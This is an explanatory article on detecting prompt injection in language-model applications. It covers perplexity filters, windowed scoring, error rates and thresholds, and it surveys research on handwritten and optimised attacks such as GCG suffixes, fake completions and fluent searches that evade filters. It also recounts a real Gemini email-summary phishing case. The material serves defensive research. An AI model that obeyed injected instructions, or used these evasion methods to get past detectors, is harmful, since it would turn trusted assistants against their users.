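# Detecting prompt injection with known-answer checks, DataSentinel and perplexity filters: how they work and what they miss

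## What is an injected instruction, and what does a detector have to decide?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the software will later give the model to process, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. If the model follows that instruction, it does what the attacker wants instead of what the user or developer wants. David C dates the name to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The post also notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the attack first among risks to applications of this kind.

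A detector is a program that screens text for injected instructions before a model acts on it and labels the text clean or contaminated. Perplexity filters use a language model to measure how improbable the wording is. Trained classifiers learn from examples of attacks. Known-answer checks give a second model the text along with a small task that has a known answer, and test whether the model still gives that answer.

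Suppose a user asks an assistant each morning to summarise unread mail. Today, eleven of the twelve messages are ordinary. The twelfth looks like a supplier's newsletter, but one sentence in it tells whatever model is processing the message to add a certain link to the summary. If the attack works, the user sees the link in a summary that appears to come from an assistant they trust. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) reports a similar real case. A researcher hid an instruction in an email as white text on a white background, and when the recipient clicked to summarise the message, Google's Gemini added a fake security warning that seemed to come from Google.

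### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Before the assistant can summarise the emails, the application has to join them with the developer's instruction into one input. It usually appends one to the other, as *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes, sometimes with markers in between. The application still knows which part came from where, but the model receives a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and predicts the next one. Nothing in that operation treats an instruction differently from a newsletter.

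*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this fault back to early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voice. A caller who played that tone into the handset could phone for free. The phone companies fixed this by moving signals to a separate channel. Databases later got a similar fix, in which the programmer sends the command and the user's text as separate arguments. Standard language models have no separate channel for instructions.

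Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, derive a limit on how well anyone can tell trusted from untrusted text using only a model's internal representation of it. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, even an ideal guesser has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all, so any overlap means some error. Raw embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to individual tokens, are certain to overlap because instructions and data share a vocabulary. The word "help" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger typed it. For the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. The theorem does not give the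 size of the error, which could be one in ten or one in a billion. It also does not cover designs that process the two kinds of text separately or let an outside program decide which actions the model may take.

Most chat models get some help from tags that mark each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much models rely on those tags. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they applied it to a conversation about gardening in which every word carried the user's tag. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so style outweighed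 the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. By this account, the sentence in the newsletter works because it sounds like something a user would ask for.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, used models' answers to measure how well they do this. Each of the 9,160 test cases had a task, some text to work on and a small extra question with a one-word answer, such as the name for a group of crows. The question appeared once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the text, where it should not. Of the questions a model answered among the instructions, the score is the share it ignored in the text. GPT-4 scored 20.8% with a basic prompt and 95.3% with the best prompt they found, and even then it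 answered hundreds of questions it should have ignored. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven small open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of questions they answered among the instructions fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. These results are for 2024 models, and later ones resist simple injections far better.

A detector has an advantage over the model it protects. It can examine the email alone, before the application combines it with other text, and it does not have to determine whether the email is untrusted. It only has to decide whether the email contains an instruction for the model.

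### Notation, and the kinds of attack

The usual notation comes from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023). The user's job is the target task, which consists of a target instruction $s_t$ ("summarise my unread mail") and target data $x_t$ (the emails). The backend model $f$ does the task, so a normal run produces $f(s_t \,\|\, x_t)$, where ‖ joins two strings. The attacker's injected task consists of an injected instruction $s_e$ (add a link) and injected data $x_e$ (the link itself). The attacker inserts both into the emails, which turns the clean text $x_t$ into contaminated text $x_c$. The attack succeeds if $f(s_t \,\|\, x_c)$ is the output the attacker wanted.

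In a handwritten attack a person words the injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, write all the common kinds as one formula,

$$x_c = x_t \,\|\, z \,\|\, s_e \,\|\, x_e$$

where $z$ is a separator, a bit of text meant to make the model more likely to follow what comes next. The kinds differ only in $z$. The last column below gives the scores from the 2023 benchmark for GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well the model carried out the injected task under attack, averaged over 49 pairings of target and injected tasks.

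| Kind | Separator $z$ | In the newsletter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | the sentence about the link simply follows the other text | 0.62 |
| Escape character | a line break or tab | the sentence starts on a new line, as if a new input had begun | 0.66 |
| Context-ignoring | a phrase telling the model to disregard earlier instructions | the phrase comes just before the sentence | 0.65 |
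| Fake completion | an invented answer to the target task | a fake summary comes first, so the job looks finished | 0.70 |
| Combined | all three separators together | line breaks, fake summary and phrase, then the sentence | highest of the five |

The separator made little difference to GPT-4, which followed even the plain version most of the time, but it matters a great deal on other models. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model followed a plain injection 6% of the time, a context-ignoring one 12% of the time, and a fake completion that copied the application's own markers 96% of the time. More recent models mostly resist the standard forms. When Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed it in 0–2% of attempts, and the exception did so in 26%.

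The attacks people have found on the open web are also handwritten. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 15,400 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Nearly all of them were explicit instructions for the model to drop its task. But the search started from known phrases, so it was bound to find familiar kinds of attack.

In an optimised attack, an automated search finds the wording. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which its inventors built to break the safety training of chatbots. It starts with a string of tokens and keeps swapping them until the model's answer begins the way the attacker wants. It uses the model's gradients (a measure of how each change would affect the output) to pick promising swaps, and random trials to choose among them. The search criterion does not include readability,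 so the result is typically gibberish, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

GCG needs access to the model's internals and a lot of computing. The attack that Jain and colleagues studied took 513,000 model evaluations. But GCG worked 97% of the time against the same Llama model, and still worked 58% of the time after Chen and colleagues had trained the model to ignore instructions in data. Other searches optimise only the separator, or the whole contaminated text. Some use a second language model to propose wordings, and these read as ordinary sentences.

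### What counts as contaminated

A filter for harmful text can miss an injected instruction, because the instruction may be harmless in itself. The sentence in the newsletter asks the reader to pass on a link, as plenty of honest emails do. Chen and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking on this point. In a jailbreak the user tries to get forbidden output from the model, whereas in an injection a third party works against the user and the developer. The injected task may be as innocent as printing a number, which does damage only because the application is scoring job applicants.

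Text can also mislead an assistant without being an injection. If the newsletter lies about the supplier's prices, the summary will repeat the lie, but the assistant is still performing the task it was given. The two cases are harder to distinguish when the injected task is the same as the target task, as when a spam message tries to make a spam filter label it harmless. The attacker can then sometimes succeed without an instruction, and Liu and colleagues concede that DataSentinel is less effective in such cases.

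A detector also has to handle text that quotes an injection without being one, such as articles about prompt injection, tutorials and source code. Of the 27,860 phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, only 12,075 were real injections. Google ran a similar scan, published in April 2026, and found that most naive matches were harmless, many of them in research papers and security articles. Khodayari and colleagues judged each match by whether the text functions as an instruction to an automated system or only describes or quotes one. Two human reviewers could apply that test with the page in front of them, but a detector has to apply it using the text alone.

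Email makes it harder still, because people routinely write to each other in the imperative. In an example from Zverev and colleagues, a colleague called Daniel asks for a short description of a team activity and a confirmation by return. The model's only instruction was to summarise, but it sent the confirmation anyway. Daniel was writing to a person and not attacking anyone, and a detector that flagged every request like his would flag a large share of ordinary email. His email differs from the newsletter in whom the writer meant to instruct, which is not always clear from the wording.

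An injected instruction need not be malicious. Some website owners leave instructions for AI systems to protect their content or spot bots, and Google found some that only asked for useful context in a summary. These are injections under the definition used here, because the author wants the model to follow the author's instructions. Whoever runs a detector decides whether it should flag them.

### Detection and prevention

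*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, divides them into prevention and detection. Prevention is meant to keep the backend model doing the target task even when the text is contaminated. The developer might put markers around the emails, repeat the instruction after them, paraphrase them, or retrain the model. Detection is meant only to establish whether the text contains an injection. If prevention works in the running example, the user gets a summary that covers all twelve emails and omits the link. A successful detector flags the twelfth email, and the application then has to act on it, for example by leaving it out or warning the user.

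Detectors are popular partly because they are easy to add. Jacob and colleagues point out that detectors work with existing models without retraining. An application developer can run one on the application's own traffic, or a model provider can run one on all its traffic, including chatbot conversations. The provider's version is harder to build because people chatting with a bot rarely inject instructions into their own conversations, so nearly every alarm on that traffic would be false.

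David C argues that developers should rely more on ordinary software limits, such as denying powerful tools to an assistant that handles mail from strangers, than on keeping bad text away from the model. Google's security team does not expect to solve injection once and for all either, according to Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

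### Error rates, and why rare attacks are a problem

A detector can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that it flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of contaminated texts that it passes, and the detection rate is one minus the FNR. Evaluating a detector requires both error rates, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every clean text.

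Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. In their 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues proposed scoring a collection of clean texts and choosing a threshold that flags no more than a given share of them, say 1%. "Detection rate at 1% FPR" (false positive rate) is then the share of attacks caught at that threshold, which allows a fair comparison between detectors that use different kinds of scores. The 1% holds only for text similar to the clean texts used to set the threshold. A threshold set on news articles may give a very different false positive rate on invoices.

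One per cent sounds strict. Whether it is depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 documents are contaminated, and that a detector has a 90% detection rate at 1% FPR:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

It raises about 1,000 false alarms for 9 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of contaminated texts and $D$ the detection rate, the share of alarms that are real is

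$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 clean documents, for half of the alarms in this example to be real. Lowering the FPR makes a detector miss more attacks. Jacob and colleagues trained a detector that caught 94.8% of attacks at 1% FPR but 65.3% at 0.1%. At 0.1% FPR, it would find six or seven of the ten contaminated documents and raise about 100 false alarms.

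Ten in 100,000 is probably too high an estimate for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, or roughly one in 124,000. That count is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses injections worded differently. The number may also be growing, since Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The share could be much higher in a mailbox that somebody has chosen to attack.

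The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the assistant does when it flags a message. At a 1% FPR, a user who gets 50 emails a day would see a false alarm about every other day, which is bearable if the assistant only adds a note but maddening if it drops the message. Tests often provide little information about the very low rates that matter most. The 2023 benchmark used 100 clean texts per task, so the smallest nonzero FPR it could measure for any one task was 1%.

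### Static and adaptive tests

A detection rate also depends on whether the attacks are adapted to the detector. In a static test, researchers run the detector on a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that others have published. In an adaptive test, they change the attacks to suit the detector, as a real attacker who knew about it would. For an optimised attack, they may only need to add a term to the search objective to find text that both steers the backend model and gets a low score from the detector. For a handwritten attack, a person may reword the sentence about the link until the email gets past the detector.

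*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sound evaluation needs both kinds of test, with a variety of target and injected tasks. Existing defences evaluated this way did worse than their inventors had reported. A good result on a static test can simply mean that the attacks in the test resemble those the designers had in mind.

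The severity of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker knows and how much computation they can use. Chen and colleagues tested their own defence fairly narrowly, using nine near-copies of the markers it filters out. In DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the backend model, the detection model and the form of the check, and lacks only a secret random string. Jain and colleagues suggest capping the number of model evaluations, because a defence that makes attacks require much more computation is useful even if it can be beaten. A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence can be beaten, but a failed one proves less, since a better search or more computation might have succeeded.

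The attack succeeds only if the newsletter gets past the detector and the assistant still adds the link. If the detector passes an injected instruction that the backend model then ignores, the detector has made an error but the attack has failed. A test that counts only the detector's misses can therefore overstate the danger.

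## How does a perplexity filter work, and what does checking text in windows add?

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text's wording is under a language model and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. It needs no examples of attacks. Researchers first tried it on strings from GCG, which are usually gibberish and so score very high. The sentence in the newsletter is plain English, so the filter has little chance of catching it.

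### From token probabilities to a threshold

The scoring model goes through the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A token with probability $p$ contributes $-\ln p$ to the score, in units called nats. A token with a 5% probability contributes 3.0 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 contributes 9.0. The perplexity of a text $x$ with $t$ tokens is the exponential of the average contribution:

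$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before token $i$. A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity depends on how the model splits text into tokens, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* points out, so a threshold set for one scoring model is of little use for another.

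A developer sets the threshold so that few clean texts exceed it. Liu and colleagues allowed at most 1% in their 2023 benchmark, but the filter flagged between 0% and 3% of other clean texts from the same tasks, and a version that checks text in windows flagged up to 4%. Rates somewhat above 1% are expected when only 100 texts per task are used to set the threshold. If the threshold is the second-highest of 100 scores, only one of those texts exceeds it, but a new text from the same source has about a 2% chance (2 in 101) of doing so.

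### The first filters

Two papers from 2023 introduced the filter as a defence against gibberish suffixes. Both dealt with jailbreaks, where the user adds the suffix to a typed request, not with injections in documents.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small open model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt with a real attack suffix scored above 200. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected for comparison scored ten times higher than the attacks. The best single threshold, about 1,000, earned an F2 score of 87.2%. (F2 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and gives more weight to the first.)

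A small classifier that used both perplexity and token count did better, scoring 94.2%. Length helped because many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were very short, while an attack prompt contained a whole request and a suffix. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts. It caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexities were similar to those of normal text.

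Considering text length alongside perplexity helps much less with emails than with chatbot messages. A classifier can learn to let a chatbot user's two-word message pass despite its high perplexity, because the message is so short. Emails are long with or without an attack, so their length does little to separate the two.

### Dilution, and why windows help

Suppose the newsletter has 500 tokens that average 3.0 nats each, for a perplexity of about 20. An attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish at 9.0 nats each. The perplexity of the whole email becomes

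$$\exp\left(\frac{500 \times 3.0 + 20 \times 9.0}{520}\right) = \exp(3.23) \approx 25$$

An increase from 20 to 25 is far too small to notice among real documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a paper on attacks against systems that look up documents, reports the perplexity of clean passages from several collections, measured with Llama-2-7B. Passages in a financial collection had a mean of 20.1 and a standard deviation of 13.9. Passages in a general-question collection had a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few must have scored in the hundreds or more. A threshold low enough to catch the email at 25 would flag a large share of such clean passages.

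Windowed perplexity avoids the dilution by averaging the nats over short stretches of text and using the highest average as the score of the whole text. In the example, a 10-token window inside the gibberish has a perplexity of exp(9.0), or about 8,100, however long the rest of the email is. A window that is half gibberish and half newsletter averages 6.0 nats, which is a perplexity of about 400. If the windows lie end to end, a run of 20 gibberish tokens always fills at least one of them, but a run of 10 might straddle two, so that neither gets the full score. Sliding the window along one token at a time solves this, but has a drawback discussed below.

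Jain and colleagues tested both versions in the other 2023 paper. They took a set of harmful requests without suffixes and set the threshold at the highest perplexity in the set, so that all of these requests passed. With 10-token windows the filter caught all of the GCG prompts against each of five models. The plain filter did nearly as well, missing 1% of the prompts against one model. Dilution was not an issue, because a 20-token suffix makes up much of a typed request. (Windows made more difference when they tuned the attack for low perplexity.)

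Both filters raised too many false alarms. On a standard set of everyday instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed one 8.9%, averaged over five scoring models. The threshold had let through every prompt in the reference set, so these rates also show that a threshold carries over poorly from one kind of text to another. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one in ten ordinary requests untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of refusing them.

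A Google DeepMind test is much closer to the newsletter example. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) scored the emails that Gemini retrieves for a user and used harmless emails to set the threshold. They generated the attacks with beam search, an automated method whose output is also unreadable.

| Model the attacks targeted | Detection rate | FPR |
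|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with strings optimised on the open model Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |

Shi and colleagues tried windows of several sizes and got the best results with 20 tokens, detecting 81% of attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of zero and 90.5% at an FPR of 0.5%. These are good results for such a simple method, although an FPR of zero only means that no email in the harmless set crossed the threshold. As they had expected, the filter did badly against attacks in readable language.

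### The price of more windows

A windowed filter flags a document if any one of its windows exceeds the threshold, so every window is another chance of a false alarm. If each of $N$ independent windows has a false-alarm chance $p$, the share of clean documents flagged is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

A document of 2,000 tokens has 200 windows of 10 tokens. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter flags about 18% of clean documents this long. Reducing that to 1% requires a false-alarm chance of about 0.005% per window, or 1 in 20,000. This takes a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

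Sliding the window one token at a time turns the 200 windows into 1,991. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten tokens and tend to cross the threshold together, so the filter flags fewer clean documents than the 86% it would flag if the windows were independent. It still flags at least 18%, because the original 200 windows are among the 1,991. At a fixed threshold, overlap catches strings that would otherwise be split across two windows, but it can also add false alarms and cannot remove any.

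*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured this effect on real text. Its detector is a trained classifier, not a perplexity filter, but it also scores overlapping windows and keeps the highest score. Each window is 15 words long and starts five words after the previous one. The clean documents were excerpts of various lengths from Hillary Clinton's emails. The last column below shows what the results would be if the windows were independent, calculated from the result for the shortest documents.

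| Words | Windows | Clean documents flagged | If windows were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

Overlap slows the growth somewhat, but a threshold that works tolerably for two-line messages still flags too many clean reports. The filter's ability to rank contaminated documents above clean ones of the same length barely changed, so the fixed threshold was at fault. The same paper set a threshold that should flag 5% of clean emails, which had a median length of 200 words, and applied it to other collections. It flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of US government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. When every document was cut to 100 words and the threshold was reset for that length, the false positive rate was at most 8.5% on every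 collection.

The remedy is to make the threshold depend on the document's length. For a false positive rate of $\alpha$ per document, the rate for each of its $N$ windows should be $1 - (1 - \alpha)^{1/N}$. This formula treats the windows as independent, so it gives a lower rate than necessary when they overlap. The longer the document, the higher a passage's perplexity must be for the filter to flag it.

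### Choosing the window length

A short window can detect a short string of gibberish, but a single rare word can also raise its perplexity sharply. A longer window reduces the effect of the rare word, but if it is too long, it also hides the gibberish. The table below extends the newsletter example, with the highest perplexity of any window that overlaps one very rare word (a single token at 12 nats) or the 20 tokens of gibberish, when all other tokens are at 3.0 nats.

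| Window length in tokens | One rare word | 20 tokens of gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 163,000 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 122 | about 8,100 |
| 10 | 49 | about 8,100 |
| 20 | 32 | about 8,100 |
| 50 | 24 | 221 |
| Whole email | 20 | 25 |

With a window of one token, the rare word has a much higher perplexity than the attack. With windows of 5 to 20 tokens, the two are easy to tell apart. The difference is smaller at 50 tokens and almost disappears when the window covers the whole email.

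A typo in a short window can make ordinary text look like an attack. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This film is good", which has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Adding one letter to the end of the last word raises the perplexity to 1,045, which is above the best threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found.

Researchers have not settled on one window length. Jain and colleagues found that 10 tokens worked best on average for attack strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, while Shi and colleagues preferred a 20-token window. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) used windowed perplexity as a baseline at five window lengths from 1 to 20 tokens. The best length depends on the length of the attacker's string, which the defender does not know. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection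 Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes a method without fixed windows that evaluates each token using its own probability and its neighbours, so a suspicious passage can have any length.

If a filter's model scores each window separately, the first few tokens have little or no text before them and look improbable even in good prose. Hugging Face measured this effect with GPT-2 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 19.44 when the model scored separate chunks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when it had at least 512 earlier tokens for each prediction. The distortion would be far greater with chunks of 10 tokens. It is better to run the model over the whole email once and then average the token scores within each window, as Shi and colleagues did.

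### Choosing the scoring model

Computing perplexity requires the scoring model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 for the other detectors in their benchmark but had to compute perplexity with an open Llama model.

The choice of scoring model has a large effect on false alarms. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the share of ordinary instructions that the plain filter flagged ranged from 2.7% with Falcon to 11.1% with Vicuna, even though each model's threshold was set in the same way. The effect of checking text in windows also varied by model, in ways a developer could not have predicted from the averages. Windows nearly tripled false alarms with Guanaco, from 5.7% to 16.2%, but reduced them with ChatGLM, from 4.4% to 2.5%. The reduction was possible because the windowed filter had a separate threshold.

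A model trained on little text of some kind will assign low probability to all text of that kind. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) gives some evidence of this from a related problem, detecting machine-written text. Its method also uses perplexity, normally computed with the open model GPT-Neo. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2, whose training data were smaller and more English-centred, raised the false positive rate by about six percentage points and worsened results on multilingual text. The effect may differ in size for attack detection, but an English-centred model is clearly a poor choice for a mailbox that receives mail in Turkish or Vietnamese.

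### Clean text that looks like gibberish

Some clean text has high perplexity under any model. Alon and Kamfonas found the highest scores among short prompts with program code, mathematics, non-English words, misspellings or unusual symbols. Shi and colleagues add web addresses to the list and doubt that one threshold and one window length can suit every topic.

Web addresses are a particular problem in email because newsletters are full of links with random tracking codes. Each character drawn at random from the 62 letters and digits carries ln 62, or about 4.1, nats of information, so no model can average a lower loss per character. If the tokeniser packs two characters into each token, a window inside the code has a perplexity of at least 62², or about 3,800, on average, compared with 8,100 for the gibberish in the worked example. An ordinary unsubscribe link can therefore score close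 to an optimised attack, and a better scoring model would not help. A developer could strip out links before scoring, but an attacker could then put text in the links, where the filter would not check it.

The same reasoning applies to order numbers, file hashes and the identifiers that fill the output of many tools. Tables should be difficult too, since they are mostly names and figures, with few words to make them predictable. But none of the tests of perplexity filters above reports a false positive rate for tables or raw tool output.

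The perplexity of ordinary prose and chat also varies a good deal. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) slid a 10-token window over 21 texts from two tasks, one on spam and one on harmful chatbot answers. Before any attack, the highest window perplexity in each text ranged from about 300,000 to 2.7 million. A threshold of 8,000, which would have caught the gibberish in the newsletter, would have flagged all 21. They concluded that any single threshold would produce many false positives or many false negatives, and that a perplexity filter is practical only alongside other defences. The sample is small, and several of the texts have identical scores and may be duplicates. But the result is consistent with the false alarms that Jain and colleagues found and the wide spread in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*.

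### Perplexity filters in a current toolkit

Developers can still get such filters ready-made. The *Jailbreak Protection* page in the documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit describes two perplexity checks for the text a user sends to a model. Both compute perplexity with gpt2-large, a version of GPT-2.

One NVIDIA check looks for gibberish at either end of a text. For texts of more than 20 words, it computes the perplexity of the beginning and of the end, and flags the text if either is above 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this default at the second-lowest score among 50 GCG attack prompts. The documentation reports that the check catches 49 of the 50, but that follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold and doesn't show how well the check would work on new attacks. The false positive rate of 0.04% on ordinary prompts is more informative. It is low partly because the check examines only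 two windows. For the same reason, the check would miss gibberish in the middle of a long email.

The other check looks for long texts with low perplexity, because many handwritten jailbreaks are long and fluent. It divides the length of the text by its perplexity and flags the text if the result is above 89.79, the average for a collection of jailbreaks. At this default threshold, it catches 31% of the jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of other prompts. NVIDIA found that some of the false positives were mislabelled examples and that many others resembled the instructions a developer writes for a model.

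Most business emails are also long and fluent. If the check counts length in characters, a clean email of 2,000 characters with a perplexity of 20 scores 100, and the check flags it. NVIDIA chose both defaults for chatbot prompts, so a developer screening retrieved documents would have to set new ones. The documentation also warns of significantly more false positives on code and non-English text.

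A perplexity filter needs little computation compared with a detector that has to generate an answer, but it still takes time. NVIDIA measured an average of about 0.1 seconds per prompt on a GPU and two to three seconds on a CPU. Shi and colleagues think the filter could add almost no computation if the backend model supplies the probabilities, since it already computes them while processing the text. Even a little computation per page adds up across the whole web, and Khodayari and colleagues ruled out perplexity scoring for their 1.2 billion pages.

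An outage can also disable the NeMo checks without the user noticing. If the toolkit cannot reach the server that computes the perplexity, it logs the failure, lets the text through and returns no error to the application.

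## Why can optimised text look ordinary to a perplexity filter?

A perplexity filter measures only how predictable the wording is, so the writer's purpose affects the score only if it changes the wording. The attacker's sentence about the link reads much like a request in a legitimate newsletter, so both get ordinary scores. A threshold low enough to flag one would usually flag the other.

An optimised attack can look ordinary to a perplexity filter, just as an injection written by a person can. The best-known optimised attacks are gibberish, but this is a side effect of the search methods that produce them, and attackers can avoid it.

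### Handwritten attacks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks, such as requests presented as role play. They ran 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records, though these contain far fewer than 3,000 different texts because they all come from the same 100 prompts. It failed even though nobody had adapted the prompts to evade it. Pratap and colleagues explain that the harmful intent lies in the meaning of such a prompt, which contains no odd string of tokens for a filter to find.

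Human readers can notice attacks that a perplexity filter misses. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. They used a filter with a sliding 10-token window and a threshold set to flag at most 5% of honest answers. They also asked 16 people who knew about the attacks to label a sample of 400 answers as attacked or not.

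| Attack on the grading model | Filter flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence claiming that most people rate the answer highly | 7% | 100% |
| Added citation of an invented book | 12% | 96% |
| Original answer followed by a polished version | 34% | 95% |
| Answer padded to make it longer | 9% | 49% |
| Answer from a model with hidden instructions for pleasing the grader | 10% | 14% |
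| Added phrase that an automated search assembled word by word | 96% | 97% |
| None (honest answer) | at most 5% | 12% |

The sentence about other people's ratings is the closest of these to a handwritten injection, because the attacker adds it to influence the model that processes the text. People noticed it every time, but the filter flagged it in 7% of cases, barely more often than it flagged honest answers. The filter did well only against the phrase from the automated search.

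### Why a search produces gibberish

GCG ignores readability, and readable strings are extremely rare among all possible ones.

Perplexity can be used to estimate how rare fluent strings are. A 20-token passage with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of 1 in 20²⁰ under the scoring model. The probabilities of all 20-token passages add up to 1, so at most 20²⁰ of them, or about 10²⁶, can have a perplexity of 20 or less. The actual number is close to this limit if 20 is typical of the model's own text, because most of the probability is then spread over passages with about that score. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings. Only about one in 10⁶⁴ is fluent by this standard, so a search with no preference for fluent strings will almost always end on gibberish, even if some fluent strings could also steer the model.

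The same numbers show how little a threshold restricts an attacker who does look for fluent text. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 20 rejects nearly every possible string but still accepts about 10²⁶ of them. If one in a trillion of those could steer the backend model, the attacker would have 10¹⁴ to choose from. To accept only a million strings, the filter would need a threshold of about 2, which would flag almost all genuine email. Real thresholds are much looser than 20. At 1,000, roughly the best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found, the filter could accept up to 10⁶⁰ strings.

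Nobody knows what share of fluent passages would work as attacks, which weakens this argument. The share also depends on the attacker's goal. Shi and colleagues point out that a jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers, but an injection may succeed only if the model calls one particular function with the right private data. Fewer passages will achieve that, and those that do are harder to find by search.

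Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, give direct evidence that gibberish is a by-product. They took two existing searches for prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. Both searches adjust a list of numbers, which a separate component turns into text. The original component chose each token without regard to its neighbours. They replaced that component with a language model and left the search method unchanged.

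The first search reduced the perplexity of successful prompts from 10³–10⁷ to 3–5, and the second reduced it from 20–28 to 4.3–5.4. The first still found successful prompts for nine of the ten models tested, and the new component added only 3–11% to the computation required by the second.

These scores are per character, so they look lower than the others in this section. At four characters per token, prose with a perplexity of 20 per token has about 2.1 per character, and 3 to 5 per character equals roughly 80 to 600 per token. The new prompts are much closer to normal text than the old ones but still more unusual than good prose, so a strict filter would catch some of them. Getting a model to write very long answers is also easier than getting it to do most injected tasks.

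The study by Alazraki and colleagues also shows that optimised text doesn't have to be gibberish. They trained small models to write hidden instructions that would raise another model's grades, giving little weight to fluency. The trained Command models mostly wrote readable advice on how to structure an answer. The trained Llama model's text was often repetitive and not fluent, and without a prompt to start from, the model produced meaningless characters. Both kinds of instructions raised the grades.

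### Searching for fluent attacks

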